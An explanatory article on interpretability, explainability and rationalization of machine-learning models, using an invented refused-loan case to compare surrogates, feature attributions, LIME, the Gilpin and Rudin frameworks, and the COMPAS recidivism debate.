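# Interpretability, explainability and rationalization of AI models

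## What there is to explain in a model, and the words used for it

Interpretability, explainability and rationalization are names for ways of understanding an artificial intelligence (AI) model and its outputs. The field that studies them is usually called explainable AI, or XAI. Many early AI programs applied hand-written rules, and a user could ask which rules had led to a conclusion. Most current systems use numbers that a computer has fitted to data, and often not even their makers can follow how those numbers produce a given answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's rise to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, set up a programme on the problem and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people certain rights over automated decisions about them.

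### A trained model and a refused loan

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The function's exact shape depends on its parameters, which are numbers set beforehand by fitting the function to data. This fitting is also called training.

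Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. The input is a row of facts about an applicant: income, existing debt, years in the present job and so on. The output is a score, and the bank refuses anyone whose score falls below a threshold. The simplest model for this is a weighted sum,

score = a + b × income + c × debt + d × years in job,

which has four parameters. Training picks the values of a, b, c and d that best match the record of past loans. A neural network does the same job with a far longer formula. It multiplies the inputs by learned weights, puts the results through a nonlinear step, and repeats this layer after layer, so that one prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, points out. For Gambhir and colleagues, who write for physicists, the difference is only one of size. Newton's law of gravity is a model in their sense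 too, with a constant that somebody had to measure.

Now an invented case. The bank uses a neural network, and the network refuses an applicant. Four descriptions of the refusal are on offer:

- (a) a printout of all the network's parameters;
- (b) the statement "debt mattered most";
- (c) a weighted sum with three terms, for debt, income and years in the present job, which gives the same verdict as the network on 92 of 100 similar applicants;
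- (d) the sentence "Your debt is too high for your income", written by a language model, a program that generates text.

### Why every parameter may not be enough

Printout (a) contains every learned number, so anyone who has it, together with the network's formula and the applicant's data, can recompute the refusal exactly. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people can have a complete description of this kind and still not understand the network. They note that the code that defines a network and trains it to recognize objects fits in under 100 lines, and that students learn it in class and can then vary it and build other things with it. The trained network has millions of weights, all open to inspection, yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

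Lillicrap and Kording argue that the weights lack compactness. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player needs only three rules never to lose. The board game Go has no known short list of rules like this. People have tried for centuries to distil it into instruction books, but any handful of rules leaves out others that matter a good deal. Image recognition looks more like Go. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed networks were no easier to understand. They attribute this to the world rather than the networks. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. These facts follow from no principle, so a system that deals with balloons well has to store them.

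This argument rests partly on how understanding feels to people who build networks, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language in which to describe a trained network briefly. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is somewhat more hopeful. It says that nothing guarantees a satisfying description, but that it seems reasonable to expect one shorter than the full list of weights and activity values. Both views could be right, since a description may be much shorter than that list and still far too long for anyone to take in. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI still described the result of ordinary training as a dense web that no human can easily decipher, and trained networks to work in simpler steps that people could trace. The argument from compactness concerns everything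 a network can do, so a short and accurate account of one refusal might exist even if no short account of the whole network does.

A system can be hard to understand even if its parts are readable. Early expert systems, which reasoned with hand-written rules, could list the rules behind a conclusion, but the list gave users little idea of the system's goals or strategy. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) recount this history in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* and conclude that modern reasoning systems can hardly count as explainable merely because they work with meaningful symbols.

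Something close to printout (a) has come up in court. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The EU's Court of Justice (2025), in *Automated credit assessment*, held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. The court suggested that one suitable way to explain this would be to state how far different data would have led to a different result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. A commentary on the ruling, *Explaining Credit Scores*, objects that the algorithm is useful even if the customer cannot read it, because experts can condense it into something a customer, or at least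 a specialist, can follow. The objection seems fair, but it still requires somebody to produce an explanation from the printout.

### Shorter descriptions

There are two ways to get something shorter than (a). The bank could have used a transparent model, meaning one that a person can understand without a separate explanation. The four-parameter sum above is an example, and so is a small decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a series of questions such as "Is the debt above €20,000?" Or the bank can keep its network and commission a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model that was not built to be understood. Descriptions (b), (c) and (d) are all post-hoc.

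Transparency comes in degrees. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if for any. A person can read off one coefficient in a weighted sum of several hundred terms, but will not hold the whole sum in mind. The line between transparent models and post-hoc methods is also not sharp. Logistic regression, a standard transparent model that predicts probabilities, needs some further arithmetic before its coefficients mean much to a reader, and that arithmetic could be called a post-hoc method. Nor does the wording of a rule show where it came from. "Refuse if debt exceeds half of income" may be the rule by which a model reaches its verdicts, or it may come from a second model fitted to the first one's behaviour. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, treats the two as different kinds of evidence because they have different origins.

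A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. "Debt mattered most" could be either. As a global statement, it might rest on a shuffling test, which randomly swaps the debt figures in the records of many past applicants and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. If shuffling debt worsens the predictions more than shuffling anything else, debt matters most on average. It may not have mattered most for this applicant, who may have been refused for a rare reason. In the loan example, (b) is a local statement about the one refusal.

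"Attribution" is also short for "feature attribution", a number for each part of the input that indicates how much that part mattered to the output. The weighted sum is the easiest case. Suppose each €1,000 of debt takes half a point off the score, this applicant owes €40,000, and the average applicant owes €10,000. Debt costs this applicant 20 points and the average applicant 5, so its contribution to the difference between them is minus 15. Molnar notes that this calculation yields the Shapley values of a linear model. Shapley values are a way of dividing a prediction fairly among the features, and SHAP is a widely used method for computing them. A neural network has no single coefficient for debt, so SHAP compares the model's outputs as different combinations of features take the applicant's values or values drawn from a reference group. The result depends on the choice of that group.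 If the applicant in the linear example is compared only with people who also owe €40,000, the contribution of debt is zero, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

Description (c) is a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate a black-box model, whose workings are hidden or too complicated for people to follow. LIME is the best-known method for building a local surrogate. It generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the network's output for each, and fits a weighted sum with few terms to those outputs. A global surrogate imitates the model over all its inputs. The natural measure for both kinds is fidelity, how often the surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. Description (c) has a fidelity of 92 percent among similar applicants. This figure doesn't show how well (c) imitates the network for other kinds of applicants,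 or how the network reached the decisions on which the two agree.

In (d), a language model has put a reason into words. Zhong observes that a language model can turn recorded evidence into a readable account without revealing how it reached its own decision. Here, though, the network refused the loan and a separate language model wrote the reason. The language model may have had the attribution scores, the applicant's file, or only the fact of the refusal to go on, and the sentence looks the same in each case. When a language model instead makes the decision itself and then states why, Afroogh and colleagues call the statement a self-explanation.

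### Unsettled words

None of these descriptions has an agreed label. Zhong sorts the literature on "interpretability" and "explainability" into three camps. The first treats interpretability as the precondition of explainability. Zhong includes in it Lipton, an early critic of loose talk about interpretability, and Rudin, who reserves "interpretable" for models built to be understood. The second holds that explainable models are interpretable by default but not the reverse. Zhong names only Gilpin and colleagues in this camp, who say an explainable model has descriptions that are both understandable and complete. The third camp uses the words as synonyms and includes Miller, who sees explanation as an answer fitted to the person who asks, and Molnar. Zhong chose the works deliberately rather than sampling them, so the sorting doesn't show how many researchers belong to each camp.

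People who work with such models don't agree on the words either. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists from companies and universities who use explanation methods on systems that process text. Ten tied interpretability to a model's internals, and ten tied explainability to its outputs. But seven said the two words are interchangeable, so at least two people must have both drawn a distinction and called the words interchangeable. Practitioners used the words more simply and consistently than academics did. The 15 were volunteers, drawn from 94 people contacted and one referral. They cannot represent the whole profession, and Dhaini and colleagues warn against treating the proportions as representative.

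| Who | How the two words relate | Applied to the bank's network |
|---|---|---|
| First camp (Lipton, Rudin) | Interpretability is the precondition of explainability | To explain the refusal, someone must first understand how the network works |
| Second camp (Gilpin and colleagues) | Explainable implies interpretable, but not the reverse | People may understand an account of the refusal that is still no valid explanation |
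| Third camp (Miller, Molnar) | Synonyms | Either word will do, for the network or for the refusal |
| 10 of 15 interviewees in Dhaini and colleagues | Interpretability concerns internals, explainability concerns outputs | The weights are a matter of interpretability, the refusal one of explainability |

The first two camps agree that whatever is explainable is also interpretable, since the first treats interpretability as a precondition of explainability. They disagree about whether the converse holds. Zhong's first camp says that a model with transparent workings explains its outputs by default, and the second denies this. Gambhir and colleagues share some ground with both. They define interpretability as insight into a model's structure and explainability as the link from that insight to what a science already knows, so explainability requires interpretability. But they also find that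 interpretable models without explainability are relatively common.

Zhong also seems wrong to place Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) in the third camp, because in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* they call the interchangeable use of the words a "misuse". They treat interpretability as passive, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as active, covering whatever a model does to clarify its workings.

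Some of this variety is harmless, but it causes problems when somebody has to check a claim. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), on AI that analyzes tissue images, finds the same inconsistency in that field and points to cases where a clinical or regulatory reviewer asks what a specific claim about a model means. "Our model is explainable" could mean that the model itself is readable, that it has a surrogate, or that it comes with a paragraph of text.

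From here on, "interpretability" means how well a person can understand a model or a description of it. "Completeness", following Gilpin and colleagues, means how accurately a description captures a model's operation, as shown by the number of situations in which a person can use it to predict the model's behavior. (Afroogh and colleagues use the same word for whether an explanation gives enough detail about the variables a model uses.) "Explainability" means interpretability and completeness together. "Rationalization" means justifying a model's output in natural language. It does not imply that the reasons were made up afterwards, except where that everyday sense is noted. Any other use of these terms appears with the writer's name. The literature does not require these definitions, but under them a description can be high in interpretability and low in completeness, or the reverse.

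## Explainable as interpretable and complete

In *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of methods for explaining deep neural networks, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) argue that a good explanation must be both interpretable and complete. They consider interpretability an advance, but not enough to justify trusting a black-box model. People must also be able to question the system, get relevant answers and audit what it did. Suppose the bank's auditor has only description (b), "debt mattered most". The auditor understands it at once, but can't tell from it whether the network would have accepted the same applicant with €5,000 less debt, or with the same debt and a higher income.

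For Gilpin and colleagues, interpretability depends on the audience, because a description of a system's internals has to be simple enough for its readers and use words they understand. Description (b) meets that test, but the auditor needs a more complete description. Each of the auditor's questions is about a situation that has not arisen, and a more complete description answers more such questions.

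Every explainable model is interpretable by definition. The further claim that an interpretable model need not be explainable is more substantive. A person may fully understand a description and still be unable to predict anything from it.

### Why it is hard to have both

ResNet, a widely used network for classifying images, has about 5 × 10⁷ learned parameters and carries out about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify a single image. A list of all these parameters and operations would describe the network completely, but a person checking one operation per second without a break would need more than 300 years for one image. A readable description must leave out most of the operations or replace them with something simpler, and it may then fail to match the network in some cases. Gilpin and colleagues write more generally that people cannot easily interpret the most accurate explanations,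 and that the most interpretable ones often have no predictive power.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves part of this formally. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. Any explanation significantly simpler than the model must then differ from it on at least one input. If it matched the model on every input, it would be a shorter program for the model than the shortest one, which is a contradiction.

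The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. A single disagreement is enough to satisfy it, so it doesn't establish whether disagreements are common or important. It also concerns the shortest program, which may be far shorter than the printout of the parameters. If the bank's enormous network refused exactly those applicants whose debt exceeds half their income, one line would explain it perfectly. So interpretability and completeness don't necessarily conflict just because a network has many parameters. The evidence that they do conflict for real networks is empirical. For example, Lillicrap and Kording report that image classifiers are difficult to compress. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold in one region of the inputs, as with a local surrogate.

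Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge an explanation method along the whole curve from its most interpretable description to its most complete one, not at a single point. For example, one method for building surrogates might give the best three-term description but gain nothing from further terms, while another is slightly worse with three terms but keeps improving up to 20. A comparison at three terms would favor the first method, even though only the second can offer an auditor more. At the complete end of the curve, Gilpin and colleagues mention DeepRED, which converts a deep network into a decision tree that can follow the network closely but can also grow very large.

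### LIME's objective

LIME, the method for building local surrogates, puts numbers on both properties. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with the following objective:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The black-box model is f, and x is the input whose output needs explaining. G is a family of candidate surrogates, such as weighted sums or decision trees. The function π_x gives more weight to inputs that are close to x. L measures how badly a surrogate g imitates f in that neighborhood, and Ω measures how complex g is, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights in a sum. LIME returns the surrogate ξ(x) with the lowest total. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues use

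L = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z runs over the altered copies of x, and z′ is the same copy in a form people can read, such as a list of which words are present. An error on a copy very different from x hardly counts.

In the version of LIME that Ribeiro and colleagues tested on text and images, they set Ω to zero for any sum with up to K terms and to infinity for any longer one. LIME therefore looks for an accurate sum within a length chosen beforehand, rather than exchanging a little accuracy for a little simplicity as its objective suggests. It does so approximately, by picking K features and then fitting their weights. Ribeiro and colleagues kept K constant and left other values for later work, so they examined one point on the curve between accuracy and simplicity. Running LIME with K at 3, then 10, then 20 would trace more of it.

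LIME has some limits that a larger K does not remove. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of image patches can explain that, because the tone doesn't belong to any particular patch. A weighted sum may also fit badly if the model is highly nonlinear even close to x. But LIME's users can at least estimate the error and report it. Gilpin and colleagues see this as the attraction of surrogates, because researchers can measure both complexity and faithfulness and so compare methods. The objective is still in standard use, and the review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) presents it when explaining how to measure fidelity.

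### Grading the refused loan

We can now place the four descriptions of the refusal on both scales. To show movement along the curve, we add a description (e), a weighted sum with 20 terms that gives the same verdict as the network on 98 of the 100 similar applicants. The grades are judgments, since Gilpin and colleagues set no thresholds.

| Description | Interpretability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
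| (a) All the network's parameters | Very low | Perfect, given the network's formula and a computer |
| (b) "Debt mattered most" | High | Low, with no figures to predict from |
| (c) Weighted sum with 3 terms | Fairly high for a reader at ease with arithmetic | Moderate: 92 of 100 similar applicants, unknown for others |
| (d) "Your debt is too high for your income" | High | Low, and nobody has checked it |
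| (e) Weighted sum with 20 terms | Moderate to low | Higher: 98 of 100 similar applicants, unknown for others |

Going from (c) to (e) cuts the disagreements from eight to two but adds 17 terms. An applicant who wants to know what to change would probably prefer (c), and an auditor would probably prefer (e). Description (d), if true, would be somewhat more informative than (b), because it gives a direction and relates debt to income. But it may be false, since the example doesn't show what the language model based it on.

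A high percentage of agreement can be misleading. If the network refuses 90 of the 100 similar applicants, the rule "refuse everybody like this" already agrees with it 90 times, so agreeing 92 times is only a small improvement. Defining completeness as anticipating behavior "in more situations" has the same weakness, because the figure depends on which situations someone chooses to count.

The grades for interpretability are also open to dispute. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, deny that weighted sums are generally easy to interpret. Adding blood pressure to temperature has no medical meaning, and the weights depend on the units. In (c), restating years in the present job as months divides that coefficient by 12, which makes job history look less important although the network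 is the same. They call such accounts "quasi-explanations" and would replace the sum with rules stated as ranges in real units. Their objection is right about ranking features by raw weights. It has less force against contributions, since weight times value is the same in months or years. Still, a loan officer may reasonably wonder what it means to trade a year of employment for some amount of debt.

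The length of a description also does not determine how hard it is to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of rules about the food and medicines of invented aliens, and found that newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated terms did. LIME's penalty depends only on the number of terms, not on what they are. A credit analyst may find a sum of 20 familiar quantities easier to use than a sum of five that the analyst first has to learn.

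### Processing, representation and systems built to explain themselves

All the descriptions of the loan concern what Gilpin and colleagues call processing. They explain why a particular input led to a particular output, much as a trace shows the steps a program took. Surrogates explain processing, as do salience maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output. Researchers can evaluate a surrogate directly by measuring how closely it approximates the original model. A salience map does not predict outputs, so Gilpin and colleagues propose a substitute task. Researchers cover each part of an image in turn, record how much the network's output changes, and check how well the map agrees with this slow but direct measurement.

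An explanation of representation concerns the information inside a network, and resembles a description of a program's data structures. It has fewer parts to deal with. ResNet's operations, for example, are organized into about 100 layers, each of which computes between 64 and 2,048 channels of information per pixel. An auditor might ask whether some layer of the bank's network encodes the applicants' sex, which is not in their files. For explanations of this kind, Gilpin and colleagues suggest testing whether a layer, a neuron or a combination of neurons can perform some other task, such as detecting a concept, and whether it can reveal a bias. They describe a test of concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that match a human concept. Researchers trained several versions of one network on images with the class name printed over them. The printed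 name was more reliable in some training sets than in others, so only some versions came to depend on it. A good vector for the text should show high activity only in those versions.

Gilpin and colleagues also include systems that engineers build to explain themselves. Some display the weight they give to different parts of the input. Others are trained on explanations written by people and produce a "because" sentence, which later authors count as rationalization. Gilpin and colleagues suggest evaluating these systems through human judgment and the detection of bias. They note that human judgment is a difficult test because an explanation that seems unreasonable may reflect a bad decision or poorly explain a good one. A reasonable explanation can also accompany a decision made by unreasonable rules.

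The scheme is weak here because completeness is meant to separate explainable systems from merely interpretable ones, but the evaluations proposed for systems that explain themselves do not directly compare the explanation with the model. Human judges can make up for this by using the explanation to predict what the model will do, but not by only rating how sensible the explanation sounds.

An explanation that is far from complete may still be useful for detecting bias. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME's short explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. These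 few words were enough to discredit the classifier, although nobody could have reconstructed it from them. Gilpin and colleagues allow for explanations that are complete about one critical characteristic of a model but much easier to read than a full account of every decision.

### What "complete" means

Gilpin and colleagues use "complete" in at least three senses. It means accurate when they write about describing a system's operation, exhaustive when they cite the full list of operations and parameters, and predictive when they write about anticipating behavior. Printout (a) has all three properties, which makes the differences easy to miss, but a shorter description can have one without the others. "Debt mattered most" may be accurate, but it is not exhaustive and is little use for prediction. The 20-term sum predicts well near this applicant, but it misdescribes how the network computes,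 since the network does not add up 20 terms.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, had already separated two of these ideas, using terms from formal logic. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is how truthful each part of an explanation is about the underlying system, and completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation describes. They treat the two as separate design choices. A designer lowers soundness by explaining the system through a simpler model than it uses, and lowers completeness by explaining only part of its reasoning. In a study with a music recommender, they presented its committee of 100 decision trees either as it was or through a single simpler tree, and separately varied how many of the listeners with similar tastes they showed.

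The distinction changes how the loan descriptions compare. For Gilpin and colleagues, (c) is more complete than (b) because it predicts more. For Kulesza and colleagues, (b) is the sounder of the two if it is true, because (c) replaces the network with a different model. A single score for completeness hides the difference between leaving something out and putting something else in its place. The auditor needs to know which has happened. An omission calls for further questions, whereas a substitution may give wrong answers to questions the auditor has already asked. (Researchers who trace the working parts of a network use "completeness" in yet another sense, for whether they have found every part that contributes.)

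Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, revise the 2018 scheme. They keep its structure but rename completeness "fidelity", which they consider the more common word, and divide fidelity into soundness and completeness. An explanation is complete in their sense if it gives enough information to compute the output for a given input. They note that this definition is more specific than what Gilpin and colleagues meant.

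This repair is sensible but hard to carry out. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) examined 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality. They also distinguish correctness from completeness, but combine them under fidelity because the two are difficult to evaluate separately. For feature attributions, at least, each has its own test. To check correctness, researchers delete features from the input, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and the output should change quickly. To check completeness, they start with an empty input and restore the features in the same order. If the attribution has captured what matters, a few features should be enough to bring back the original output.

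Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, tries to make the whole scheme numerical. Explainability becomes a product,

E = I × C × U,

in which each factor is a number up to 1. Interpretability, I, depends on how well an identifiable relation between inputs and outputs, such as a set of rules, approximates the system. Completeness, C, is how closely the explanation adheres to that relation. Understandability, U, falls as the explanation becomes more complex than its reader can tolerate. One of the two formulas that Porcedda proposes for it is U = exp(−(ω / 3ω_b)²), where ω is the complexity of the explanation and ω_b the complexity the reader tolerates.

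Porcedda uses "interpretable" and "complete" differently from Gilpin and colleagues. If the bank discloses all of surrogate (c), C is 1, even though (c) disagrees with the network on eight applicants in 100; the disagreement lowers I instead. Porcedda also gives maximum interpretability to any system whose algorithm and operations are all accessible, so publishing printout (a) would apparently make the bank's network maximally interpretable, the opposite of what Gilpin and colleagues hold. Porcedda states when C reaches its maximum but gives no formula for intermediate values.

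A rough calculation shows how much the result then depends on the reader. Porcedda's measure of complexity is meant for if-then rules, but if each term of a weighted sum counts as one clause, (c) has a complexity of 2 and (e) of 19. With I as the rate of agreement with the network, (c) scores about 0.88 and (e) about 0.01 for a reader with a tolerance of 3. For a reader with a tolerance of 30, (e) scores higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.92 for (c). Porcedda does not estimate the tolerance, so in a case like this the result would depend mostly on a guess about it.

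### A ladder or two scales

The definitions make "explainable" the name for descriptions that are high on two scales, interpretability and completeness, though Gilpin and colleagues never specify how high. The claim that explainable models are interpretable but not always the reverse suggests a single ranking instead, from opaque to interpretable to explainable. The definitions do not fit that ranking well, because it has no place for printout (a), which is perfectly complete and almost impossible to interpret.

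A description can be high on both scales, like the four-parameter sum that the bank might have used in place of its network, or low on both, like a long, mistaken report full of jargon. The trade-off holds only among the best available descriptions of a complicated model. With other descriptions, it is often possible to improve one property without worsening the other, for example by correcting an error in (d) without making it longer.

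The two scales are fully independent only if completeness means what a description allows someone to anticipate in principle. If it meant what a person could anticipate without a computer, the printout would score near zero for completeness, because nobody could follow it. Gilpin and colleagues call such a printout perfectly complete, so they must mean what it allows in principle. Yet they also propose to evaluate completeness by whether an explanation enables a person to predict the model, and a test with human subjects measures some combination of completeness and interpretability.

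Gilpin later moved further from ordering these concepts as levels. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) list four qualities of an explanation: interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (its depth or detail) and faithfulness, which they equate with what the 2018 paper called completeness. They propose a label, similar to a nutrition label, that lists each quality separately. Developers and regulators would need high faithfulness, people who work with the system would need medium faithfulness, and low faithfulness would be enough for people who only need confidence in a decision.

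### When a simplified description is wrong to give

Gilpin and colleagues (2018) worried about low faithfulness combined with high confidence, a concern they took from Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the model as its form allows, and persuasive if it gives up some faithfulness to suit its user. If researchers score explanations by how people respond to them, and journals publish the methods that score best, the field may drift toward persuasion without anyone intending it. Herman suggests two steps. A researcher might first grow a decision tree to a depth of 40 to match the model, then cut away everything below a depth of 10 for the reader. Comparing the two trees would show how much faithfulness was lost in the simplification.

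Gilpin and colleagues do not object to simplified descriptions of complex systems, but they consider it unethical to offer one to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. They consider it even worse to optimize the description to hide undesirable features. Suppose the bank's network relies partly on applicants' postcodes. If several three-term surrogates had similar fidelity, the bank could choose one that omits the postcode. This would be the kind of explanation that Gilpin and colleagues condemn most strongly, even though every figure the bank reported would be correct.

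The condition also applies to some of the methods they survey. They describe certain explanations of processing as admittedly unrepresentative of the decision process, and as a way to justify outputs and build trust. By their own standard, such explanations are acceptable only if users can understand how far the explanation departs from the model. Disclosing the gap may not be enough. The bank could print "92 percent fidelity among similar applicants" under description (c), but an applicant who doesn't know what fidelity means, or which applicants count as similar, would be no better able to judge how far to rely on the description.

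## Models built to be understood

An explanation can misdescribe a model only if it is separate from the model, so some researchers want important decisions to come from transparent models. The bank would replace its network with the four-parameter sum, and nobody would need descriptions (b) to (e). The best-known argument for this is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls transparent models "interpretable" and uses "explainable" for a black box with a second model added to explain it. Interpretability is therefore the stronger property for Rudin but the weaker one for Gilpin and colleagues.

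### What makes a model transparent

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three properties that people may have in mind when they call a model transparent.

A model is simulatable in Lipton's strict sense if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A loan officer can do this for the four-parameter sum with a pocket calculator. Decision trees are a less clear case, because a tree with 12 yes-or-no questions for every applicant can have 4,096 endings. The officer could easily trace one decision but could not take in the whole tree. Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

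Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. A tree node that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this standard, but even a short weighted sum of five anonymous features does not. Coefficients can also be harder to interpret than they look. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

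Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, so the bank can refit its model to new records every month and trust that the procedure will work. Lipton notes that deep networks have no such guarantee.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A weighted sum of 10,000 terms is still algorithmically transparent, but nobody can simulate it. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that large ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Linear models also often need heavily processed features to match a deep network's accuracy, which makes them less decomposable. So the bank could not satisfy Rudin just by picking the right type of model. Rudin accepts much of this, and holds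 that each field needs its own definition and that models range from fully transparent to lightly constrained. For tabular data, Rudin often favors models with few terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Jacovi and Goldberg, who study the interpretation of language-processing systems, go further and treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs testing like any other.

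### The case against separate explanations

Rudin mainly criticizes the use of a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behavior, as surrogate (c) does. If the copy were perfect, the bank could use it instead of the network and would never have needed a black box. A separate explanation of a true black box must therefore be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time misdescribes the other 10 percent of cases. Rudin argues that people cannot trust such an explanation, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

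The bank can avoid part of this problem by running (c) on every applicant and withholding the explanation whenever the two models' verdicts differ. But this check cannot show that the models agree for the same reason, which is the more serious problem. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the available data, so a surrogate might achieve high fidelity with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." That rule would be a false account of how the black box makes its predictions. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

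The argument has less force against explanations that don't try to copy the model. "Debt mattered most" can be true of the network even though no one could use that statement in the network's place. Rudin objects that such explanations leave out too much. Her example is two saliency maps for the same photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so a viewer learns which part of the picture the network uses but not how it uses it. Researchers often show the map only for the correct label, which hides the problem.

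Lipton is less hostile to post-hoc explanation. People explain their own decisions this way, and the process they use to explain may differ from the one they used to decide. Such explanations can still be informative, and a black-box model can be explained this way without losing accuracy. But Lipton warns against optimizing explanations to satisfy their audience, and points to admissions decisions in which praise for "leadership" or "originality" disguised racial or gender discrimination.

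### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's chief example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will offend again. Courts and jails in the United States use it, and its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression fitted to data on 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The regression used race, age, sex, earlier offenses, the level of the charge and whether the person later reoffended to predict who would receive a medium or high score. With the other factors held equal, black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to receive one.

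Rudin regards this regression as a surrogate that used the wrong reasons. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the real formula. The maker's documentation presented the score as a weighted sum in which age had a constant weight. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belong to people with no criminal record, would fall along a straight line. Instead, the lowest raw scores for general reoffending decrease by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, 0.032 from then until 50, and 0.021 after that. After they subtracted this curve, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. A regression that misdescribes the effect of age can wrongly attribute part of it to race, because age and race are correlated.

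This illustrates the problem well, but it doesn't settle what COMPAS does. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, and they say that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. They criticize ProPublica for assuming a linear effect of age, but the published regression sorts people into three age bands, which is cruder than a curve but not linear. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica described the regression as a statistical test, not as a reconstruction of the formula. One of ProPublica's main findings doesn't depend on the regression or on knowing the formula. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black people and 23 percent of white people as higher risk.

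Northpointe later replied that its published equation was only an informal description. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker took this to mean that the formula may transform age, as they had guessed. If the formula had been public, anyone could have checked this in minutes.

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that fits in a few lines. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

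- is a man aged 18 to 20, or
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offenses, or
- has more than three earlier offenses,

and otherwise predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimizes

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.005, a further rule must reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to be included in the CORELS model. LIME's objective also adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of error, but it measures error against a black box's outputs rather than, as CORELS does, against what happened to real defendants.

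*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 66.5 percent for its rule lists across ten test sets from Broward County, and 66.0 percent for COMPAS, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sets. Neither figure is far above the accuracy of about 55 percent that someone would have achieved in ProPublica's data by predicting that nobody would reoffend. The similar results may therefore mainly show that reoffending is hard to predict from this kind of information. The rule lists also had the advantage of training on data from the same county. The company equivant made a similar objection to another very short model in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that the model lacked validation on outside data.

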